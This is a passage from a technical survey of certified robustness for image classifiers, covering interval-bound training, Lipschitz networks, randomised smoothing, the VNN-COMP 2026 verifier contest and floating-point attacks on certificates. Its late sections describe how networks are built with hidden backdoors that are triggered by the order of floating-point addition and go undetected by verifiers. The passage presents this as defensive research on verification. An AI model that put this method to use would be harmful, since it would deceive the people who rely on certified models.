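Training also has to approach the target radius gradually. Kolter and Mądry report that a network trained at ε = 0.1 from the start learns to give every digit the same probability and never recovers. This is probably because an untrained network's intervals are very wide, so ten equal scores, which give a loss of ln 10 (about 2.3) at any radius, are a large improvement.

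Their schedule instead spent five epochs (passes through the training data) at radii from 0 to 0.01, five at 0.05 and fifteen at 0.1. IBP certified no test images at radius 0.1 during the first five epochs, but it certified 83% by the end of the next five. Clean error jumped from 2.3% to 16.2% when the training radius rose to 0.05, then fell again as training continued. Larger experiments use smoother schedules. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, the radius rises linearly to 8/255 over the first 100 of 200 epochs.

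### Tighter bounds often train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same architectures with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε, using an ordinarily trained MNIST network. The table's other columns give certified accuracy in per cent for convolutional networks, at ℓ∞ radius 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10.

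| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN with IBP limits for hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| Parallel lines (Fast-Lin, DeepZ) | 3.00 | 69.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

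hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons but keeps the exact linear relation for stable ones. IBP came first in every column. On fully connected networks it lost once, by 0.7 points, to CROWN with IBP limits on FashionMNIST.

IBP's looser bounds can't be an advantage in themselves, because hBox is provably tighter and so certifies every image that IBP certifies on any given network. The best possible network for hBox is therefore at least as good as the best for IBP. Since hBox did worse in all six comparisons, gradient descent must have failed to find the best weights for hBox.

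### Jumps and curvature in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss. The first is discontinuity, which a single neuron can produce. If the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and w a trainable weight, the true minimum is 1 for any w between −1 and 1. CROWN sets the slope of the neuron's lower line to 0 when w is negative and to 1 when w is positive, so its lower bound is 1 for negative w, drops to 0 as w passes zero and then rises with w. The gradient does not reflect this drop, so a training step can cross it and end up with a much worse loss. hBox has similar jumps where a neuron becomes stable.

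The second property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If we shift the first layer's weights by an amount t in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in t. With parallel lines, each slope u/(u − l) depends on t, so the bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can multiply from layer to layer. For three affine maps of width 100, the derivation by Jovanović and colleagues allows a degree of up to 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent stalls. Parallel lines give a continuous bound, so discontinuity can't explain their poor results.

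The most direct test of discontinuity used loosened intervals. One version widened every neuron's limits by a constant ω. Others widened them by amounts between 0 and ω that jump as the weights change, so their intervals are tighter than those of the constant version. The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST, averaged over four runs.

| ω | No jumps | Few jumps | 100 times as frequent | 1,000 times as frequent |
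|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.0% | 83.1% | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% |

The three versions with jumps are about equally tight, so the fall from left to right among them is good evidence that frequent jumps harm training. The benefit of the extra tightness outweighed the harm from a few jumps. A network that answers "1" to every image gets an accuracy of 11.3%. The evidence on sensitivity is weaker, because the relaxations that differ in sensitivity also differ in other ways.

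Jovanović and colleagues also modified the tighter relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity. No modification beat IBP, often because improving one property made another worse.

### How far later work removed the paradox

The training method CROWN-IBP combines two bounds. It uses IBP for the hidden layers and starts with CROWN for the output, then shifts weight to the plain IBP bound as ε grows. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retuned IBP and CROWN-IBP training for *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, one CROWN-IBP network had a clean accuracy of 76.33% and a certified accuracy of 60.94%. The IBP network with the highest certified accuracy reached 69.18% and 55.99%, so the tighter bound helped.

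At 8/255 the advantage disappeared. CROWN-IBP reached 52.47% clean and 34.41% certified accuracy, against 52.59% and 35.09% for IBP. The best settings at 2/255 kept a large share of the CROWN bound to the end of training, while those at 8/255 phased it out almost completely. The paradox therefore seems to depend on the radius. Fewer neurons are unstable in a smaller ball, which may make the jumps rarer, but this experiment did not test that explanation.

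### Combining attacks with intervals

IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and an attack underestimates it, so several newer methods aim for an estimate in between. SABR first runs an attack inside the ball, then applies IBP to a small box around the point it finds. In the original running example with ε = 1/2, the worst point is (0.5, 0.5). A box of radius 0.1 that lies inside the ball and has a corner at this point is centred at (0.6, 0.6). Over this box, the first neuron outputs at least 1 and the second at most 0.2, so SABR would train on a margin of 0.8, compared with the true minimum of 1 and IBP's lower bound of 0 for the whole ball.

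MTL-IBP minimises (1 − α) times the attack loss plus α times the IBP loss. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training and α = 1 gives IBP training. TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and an attack to the rest, so that their errors partly cancel.

None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound, so a low value does not prove that a network is robust. The certificates come from a separate verifier after training, usually one that uses branch and bound.

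In their AD-CERT method, Melis and colleagues changed the attack part of the loss. The new network learns to give an attacked image the class probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher network gives the clean one. As they lowered the weight of the IBP term from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photographs, accuracy rose on both clean and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the IBP term became too weak to keep the network verifiable.

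### One architecture and one verifier

Published comparisons of these methods often used different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning. Mao, Balauca and Vechev compared the methods again using one seven-layer convolutional architecture, one verifier and systematic tuning. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled normalisation layers. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as percentages. EDAC is a strong form of adversarial training.

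| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 89.18 | about 0 | 72.42 | 78.95 | about 0 | 42.48 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 48.25 | 32.59 | 32.77 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |

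At 2/255 the mixed losses clearly improved on IBP, with MTL-IBP certifying 8.4 points more. At 8/255 MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy was 0.13 points, down from 0.47 in the original publications, but its clean accuracy was still almost six points higher.

For the IBP networks, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differ by at most 0.2 points, so the certificates are nearly tight and a better verifier could raise certified accuracy very little. The IBP networks are, however, less accurate and less robust than adversarially trained ones. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differ by 3.3 points, so a better verifier could still help.

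The "about 0" entries for adversarial training are based on only ten images. Mao and colleagues ran the verifier on the first ten, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. It failed on all ten, and they tested no more. If those ten were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with the verifier succeeding on up to about a quarter of all images.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos objected to comparing methods using only one network from each, since every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They tried 300 settings per method and compared all of each method's best trade-offs. At 8/255 the older methods were competitive, and IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the best certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy. It was important for both methods to keep more weight on the ordinary loss than previous work had.

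They also chose settings on the test set, as is common in the field, then measured the effect of this practice by choosing them on held-out training images instead. The results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255, so published certified accuracies, including most of those below, are probably somewhat too high.

### Networks with small Lipschitz constants

Other researchers build the bound into the network instead of the loss. If every layer has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and a perturbation of size ε changes the vector of scores by at most ε. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2 ε, so the smallest margin divided by √2 is a certified radius, which takes one forward pass to compute.

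Networks trained to be certifiable mostly use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve Euclidean length and so avoid most of the looseness in the product of norms. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them. The first penalises the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix, which pushes W toward orthogonality but does not guarantee it. The second uses a formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ) to turn any trainable matrix θ into an orthogonal one. The third restricts the optimiser to the set of orthogonal matrices.

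A network with a small Lipschitz constant may still have tiny margins, so the training loss typically subtracts √2 ε from the correct class's score, which requires that class to outscore the others by at least that much. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it, while the Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

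In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. They proved that a convolution acting on one channel, with wraparound at the edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. They therefore replaced convolutions with shifts placed between orthogonal matrices. The activation takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged, which can reproduce the MaxMin activation described earlier.

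Quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised certified accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes from 22.9% to 30.0% at ℓ2 radius 1. Earlier Lipschitz networks had gained little from extra size.

These ℓ2 results can be compared with the ℓ∞ results above only indirectly, by converting the radii. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius r fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius √3072 r, or about 55r. One LipNeXt network certified 55.8% of test images at ℓ2 radius 108/255, which therefore also certifies them at ℓ∞ radius 1.95/255. IBP certified nearly the same share, 55.99%, at 2/255, but its clean accuracy was 67.49%, compared with 92.7% for LipNeXt. The comparison is unfair to IBP, because LipNeXt had 512 million parameters and trained on additional generated images.

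In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, a specialised Lipschitz architecture called SortNet certified 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, more than any ReLU network. At 2/255 it certified 56.94%, well below networks trained with mixed losses.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier, one that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the base network's most frequent answer. It doesn't require analysing the weights, because averaging over noise limits how quickly the vote can change as the input changes. If the winning class has probability at least p > 1/2 under noise of standard deviation σ, the certified ℓ2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. In the procedure of *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*,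 100 noisy copies select the class and 10,000 more give a lower limit on p that is wrong with probability at most 0.001. Even if all 10,000 agree, the radius at σ = 0.25 can't exceed about 0.8. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that no single noise level works well at both small and large radii. Many recent systems first remove the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, which adds computation to each of the thousands of evaluations.

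### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The table lists the highest certified accuracies in these comparisons for methods that analyse the network itself.

| Dataset | Norm and ε | Method | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | IBP, retuned | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
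| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT (best ReLU network) | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Small leads in this table mean little, because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found that retraining with a different random seed can shift results by about half a point. They ignored smaller differences. By that standard, plain IBP and AD-CERT are level on MNIST at 0.3, where AD-CERT certified 93.98%. On ImageNet at 36/255, LipNeXt also leads an earlier Lipschitz network that used generated images by only half a point.

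Smoothing remains stronger on ImageNet at large ℓ2 radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 for a network with built-in randomness, higher than the smoothing methods in its comparison. In the ImageNet comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), diffusion-based smoothing has the highest certified accuracy but runs 9 to 12 times slower than the paper's proposed method. On MNIST, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reaches 92.0% at ℓ2 radius 1.25.

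### The remaining gap to adversarial training

Melis and colleagues compared each AD-CERT network with its adversarially trained teacher, which had the same architecture. Accuracies are percentages, and all radii are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset and ε | Teacher, clean | AD-CERT, clean | Teacher, under attack | AD-CERT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 93.83 | 93.98 |
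| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 79.21 | 72.41 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 53.69 | 41.99 | 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 40.06 | 33.16 | 28.19 |

On MNIST, the certified network is provably more robust than the teacher on this test set, because its guaranteed accuracy exceeds the teacher's accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy falls by almost 20 points, while the robust figures differ by about six.

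The gap is much wider when adversarial training can use more computation and data. Brau and colleagues put the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for the benchmark's usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. That network trained on 300 million generated images. Lipschitz networks also benefit from generated images, but slowly. Each doubling of the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy.

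## Competitions and audits of verification tools

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that produced it. In most of the studies above, researchers ran their own verifiers on networks they had chosen. The annual VNN-COMP contest gives a more independent comparison because its organisers run every tool. Several research groups have also tried to make verifiers issue false certificates.

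### How VNN-COMP works

Each problem in the contest consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related problems, and whoever proposes it sets the time limits, which should add up to at most six hours. The limit is 20 seconds per problem for a set of small sentence classifiers and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The tools run on rented cloud machines of equal cost, with settings that their developers supply. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half the participants choose.

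A wrong verdict loses 15 times as many points as a correct one gains, so a guess raises a tool's expected score only if it has at least about a 94% chance of being right. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

### Results in 2026

Thirteen tools entered in 2026. The table gives results reported by Ladner and colleagues for six of them on the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems.

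| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Problems solved | Share solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59.0% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46.0% | 14 |

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if these fail. It solved almost half of the problems without branch and bound.

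Some verification problems that were once hard have become routine. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons and five inputs. When researchers first tried to verify them, the checks took days for some properties and never finished for others. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the time limit.

The largest network in the contest, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some of these allow only a single pixel to change. The next two largest networks, with 68 and 67 million parameters, have only five and two inputs. By contrast, no tool proved any of the 45 properties of three traffic-sign classifiers, which have fewer than 2 million parameters each and weights mostly restricted to 1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of these properties, and the other nine remained open.

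### How the choice of benchmarks affects the results

Almost a third of the problems concern the small sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons. α,β-CROWN solved all of these and 90.9% of the rest, so its overall figure of 93.8% is not an estimate of how often it would succeed on other networks.

The choice of problems can also make a tool look worse. One benchmark uses six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and the tool settled 95% of them. He then chose 60 problems of varying difficulty, including 18 on which the tool had run out of time. In the contest, which allowed about six minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the 60.

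α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Its team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24, including the three on which α,β-CROWN did not come first, so proposing benchmarks does not seem to explain the tool's success. Tuning is harder to rule out, because many benchmarks return from earlier years and teams can adjust their tools' settings to them. Ladner and colleagues suggest reducing tuning in future contests.

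### Incorrect and conflicting verdicts

Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result. The published counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less serious because anyone can detect them by running the network. Agate had 955 incorrect results, and its author attributes its poor performance partly to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on a problem whose answer is still unknown, probably for an invalid counterexample, since the organisers would have had no grounds for rejecting a proof.

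Since a false proof can go unnoticed, the absence of a penalty is only weak evidence that a tool is sound. One entry, SobolBox, estimates a network's output range by sampling inputs and searching for the most extreme outputs. It reports that a property holds if this range contains no violation, although the true range may be wider. Its own description calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", yet 204 of them earned full points. On a benchmark of networks with two inputs, SobolBox tied for first place.

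The results for vision transformers are also hard to interpret. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On CIFAR-100, which uses convolutional networks, ACT proved only 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. It may have a much better method for transformers, or it may be certifying false properties. The contest results can't show which, because the transformer benchmark's proposers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

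In at least one case, tools earned points for contradictory verdicts. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and found counterexamples to the other 16. Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so each must have refuted at least one property that α,β-CROWN proved. None of the three received a penalty. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that misses the required output by up to 0.0001 earns full points but doesn't invalidate anyone's proof. The organisers introduced this compromise because rounding can decide the outcome this close to the boundary.

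### Benchmarks with known answers

Organisers can catch false proofs without relying on other tools by constructing problems whose answers they already know. One VNN-COMP benchmark consists of 100 random 3SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, translated into networks with one hidden layer, much as in the hardness proofs. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 100 problems.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. Most verifiers run an attack first, so an easily found counterexample would end the run before the verifier attempted a proof. The benchmark's designers trained the networks to give wrong answers at chosen points but correct and robust answers at most other inputs, so that attacks would miss the planted points. The original collection has 206 planted counterexamples across 26 networks, including perceptrons, convolutional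 networks and transformers.

The 2026 contest included a version with two networks and 60 problems. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 problems, Vibecheck for 39 and PyRAT for seven. NeuralSAT received eight penalties, all on problems where α,β-CROWN had found a valid counterexample. In each case NeuralSAT either certified a false property or submitted an invalid counterexample. The two networks use only affine, convolutional and ReLU layers, so this version can't expose errors in how a verifier handles attention or activations other than ReLU.

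### Rounding errors, even in linear certificates

A verifier with no programming errors can still issue a false certificate because of rounding. Even for a linear classifier, the computed radius can be slightly too large if the computer rounds the dual norm down or the quotient of margin and norm up.

The error is easy to see in arithmetic with three significant digits. At (1, 1), the linear margin x₁ + x₂ is 2 and the ℓ2 norm of the weights is √2, which rounds to 1.41. Dividing 2 by 1.41 gives a radius of 1.42, while the true radius is about 1.414. The point (−0.002, −0.002) is about 1.417 from (1, 1), inside the certified ball, but its margin is −0.004.

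Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for points that violate robustness certificates in ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Their attack takes a step of the certified length toward the decision boundary, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values. For ReLU networks, it first moves an image in small steps until the prediction changes. It then runs the verifier on the ball around the original image whose radius is the distance moved. If the verifier certifies this ball, the certificate is false, because the ball contains an image with a different prediction.

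The computed length of a perturbation can also be wrong, so Jin and colleagues used two criteria for linear classifiers. The weaker criterion requires that the computed length not exceed the radius, and the stricter one applies the same limit to a guaranteed upper bound on the true length.

| Classifier | Source of the certificate | Violations, weaker criterion | Violations, stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
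| Random linear classifiers | exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear SVMs on MNIST, worst of 45 | exact formula | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| MNIST network with one hidden neuron | β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons | mixed-integer solver | 15.8% | not tested |
| MNIST, highest rate found | randomised smoothing | 21.1% | not tested |

The stricter criterion gives stronger evidence because it excludes errors in measuring the perturbation. Even under this criterion, certificates from the exact linear formula can be false, though rarely for the trained classifiers. For the random classifiers, the violation rate rose with the number of inputs, because more operations accumulate more rounding error, and then levelled off.

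These violations occur at the very edge of the certified ball. In one MNIST example the rounding error was in the 13th decimal place, so the attack does not show that an image well inside the ball is at risk. For networks, the certified balls were also chosen to end exactly at an adversarial example, so the rates do not apply to certificates at an ordinary fixed radius.

### Networks built to deceive a verifier

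In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) distinguish an adversary who can choose only the inputs from one who can also choose the network. According to Jin and colleagues, Jia and Rinard found violations around test images whose brightness they had adjusted, whereas the newer attack works on unmodified images.

An adversary who chooses the network can do far more damage. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network with hidden behaviour that exploits numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation solver. When Szász and colleagues tested several verifiers on this network, MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which use such solvers, failed to detect the hidden behaviour. Five configurations based on bound propagation detected it.

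Szász and colleagues also built networks that exploit the computer they run on after verification. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In single precision, adding 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ gives 512. Starting with 2²⁴, then adding the ones and −2²⁴, gives 0 because each 1 is lost to rounding. A neuron that computes this sum can detect the order of addition and switch on a backdoor that changes the network's predictions.

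They added several such detectors to an MNIST classifier with an accuracy of 98.11%. When a backdoor was active, accuracy fell to 0.11%. For one of the networks, processing ten images at a time instead of one, with the same software and GPU, raised the accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

They then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images:

| Trigger for the backdoor | Configurations that detected it every time |
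|---|---|
| Different numerical precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 10 |

The hardest backdoor never became active in the eight environments tested, but it might in others. All these networks were sabotaged, so the results are not evidence that ordinary networks behave very differently after deployment. However, they show that a certificate for a network from an untrusted source may not apply to the program that the user runs.

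### Safety margins and outward rounding

The simplest remedy is to subtract a small constant from every certified radius, but Jin and colleagues show that no fixed constant is always enough. They constructed linear classifiers whose computed radius was wrong by up to about 1,000. That radius was more than 10¹⁶, so subtracting an amount proportional to the radius would have covered the error. But a proportional correction fails when the classifier's margin is a small difference between large terms, as in the earlier example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

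Outward rounding replaces each number with an interval and rounds its lower limit down and its upper limit up after every operation. The lower limit of the final interval is a valid certified radius. This method reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero under both criteria. It takes extra computation, gives slightly smaller radii, and requires a version of every operation in the verifier that rounds outward.

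Outward rounding guarantees a bound for the real-number network but not necessarily for the deployed one. Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting interval contains the deployed network's output if the verifier adds the terms in the same order and with the same precision and rounding rules as the deployed network. On parallel hardware, the order may vary from run to run. The verifier would then have to find the order that gives the lowest result, which they suspect is an NP-hard problem.

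A cruder error allowance covers every order of addition. If each addition has a relative rounding error of at most u, a sum of n terms has an error of at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values. For the detector with 512 ones, this allowance is about 1,026, so the possible results include 0 and the verifier would have to consider the backdoor. But such allowances accumulate from layer to layer and could make the final bound too loose to certify anything.

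Another option is to change the deployed network. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which avoid floating-point errors, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit.

### Proofs checked by a separate program

Outward rounding doesn't protect against programming errors in the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature verifier correct as close to infeasible, because mature verifiers are large, complex libraries. Instead, the verifier can output a proof for a much simpler program to check.

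A counterexample is easy to check, since it is a single input. A proof of robustness has to cover the whole ball. Suppose a verifier claims that the running example is robust at (1, 1) for ε = 4/5. Both inputs are then at least 1/5, so the first neuron is always on, and the proof needs two cases:

- If the second neuron is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂. Adding x₁ ≥ 1/5 and x₂ ≥ 1/5 shows that it is at least 2/5.
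- If the second neuron is on, the margin is 3x₁ − 1/2. Multiplying x₁ ≥ 1/5 by 3 shows that it is at least 1/10.

The certificate consists of the split and the multipliers 1, 1 and 3. A checker can confirm it using exact fractions, without knowing how the verifier found the multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates of this kind so that nobody has to trust the solver. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one certificate grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients in the constraints and the length of the fractions. However, a complete proof needs a certificate for every final case, and branch and bound can produce tens of thousands of cases for a single image.

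The checker can also contain errors. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that the verifier Marabou produces proofs, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. The paper recommends writing checkers in functional programming languages, which allow exact arithmetic and a formal proof that the checker is sound. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports the first formally certified checker for neural network verification. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (May 2026) still described importing solvers' proofs into general theorem provers as future work.

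Even an exactly checked proof applies only to the network as computed with real numbers, unless it also models the rounding in the deployed network, so it would not rule out the backdoors built by Szász and colleagues. Requiring such proofs would still show whether ACT's 200 vision-transformer results are genuine, and would stop SobolBox from earning points for properties it had only sampled. VNN-COMP does not yet require them, but Ladner and colleagues call doing so a longer-term goal.
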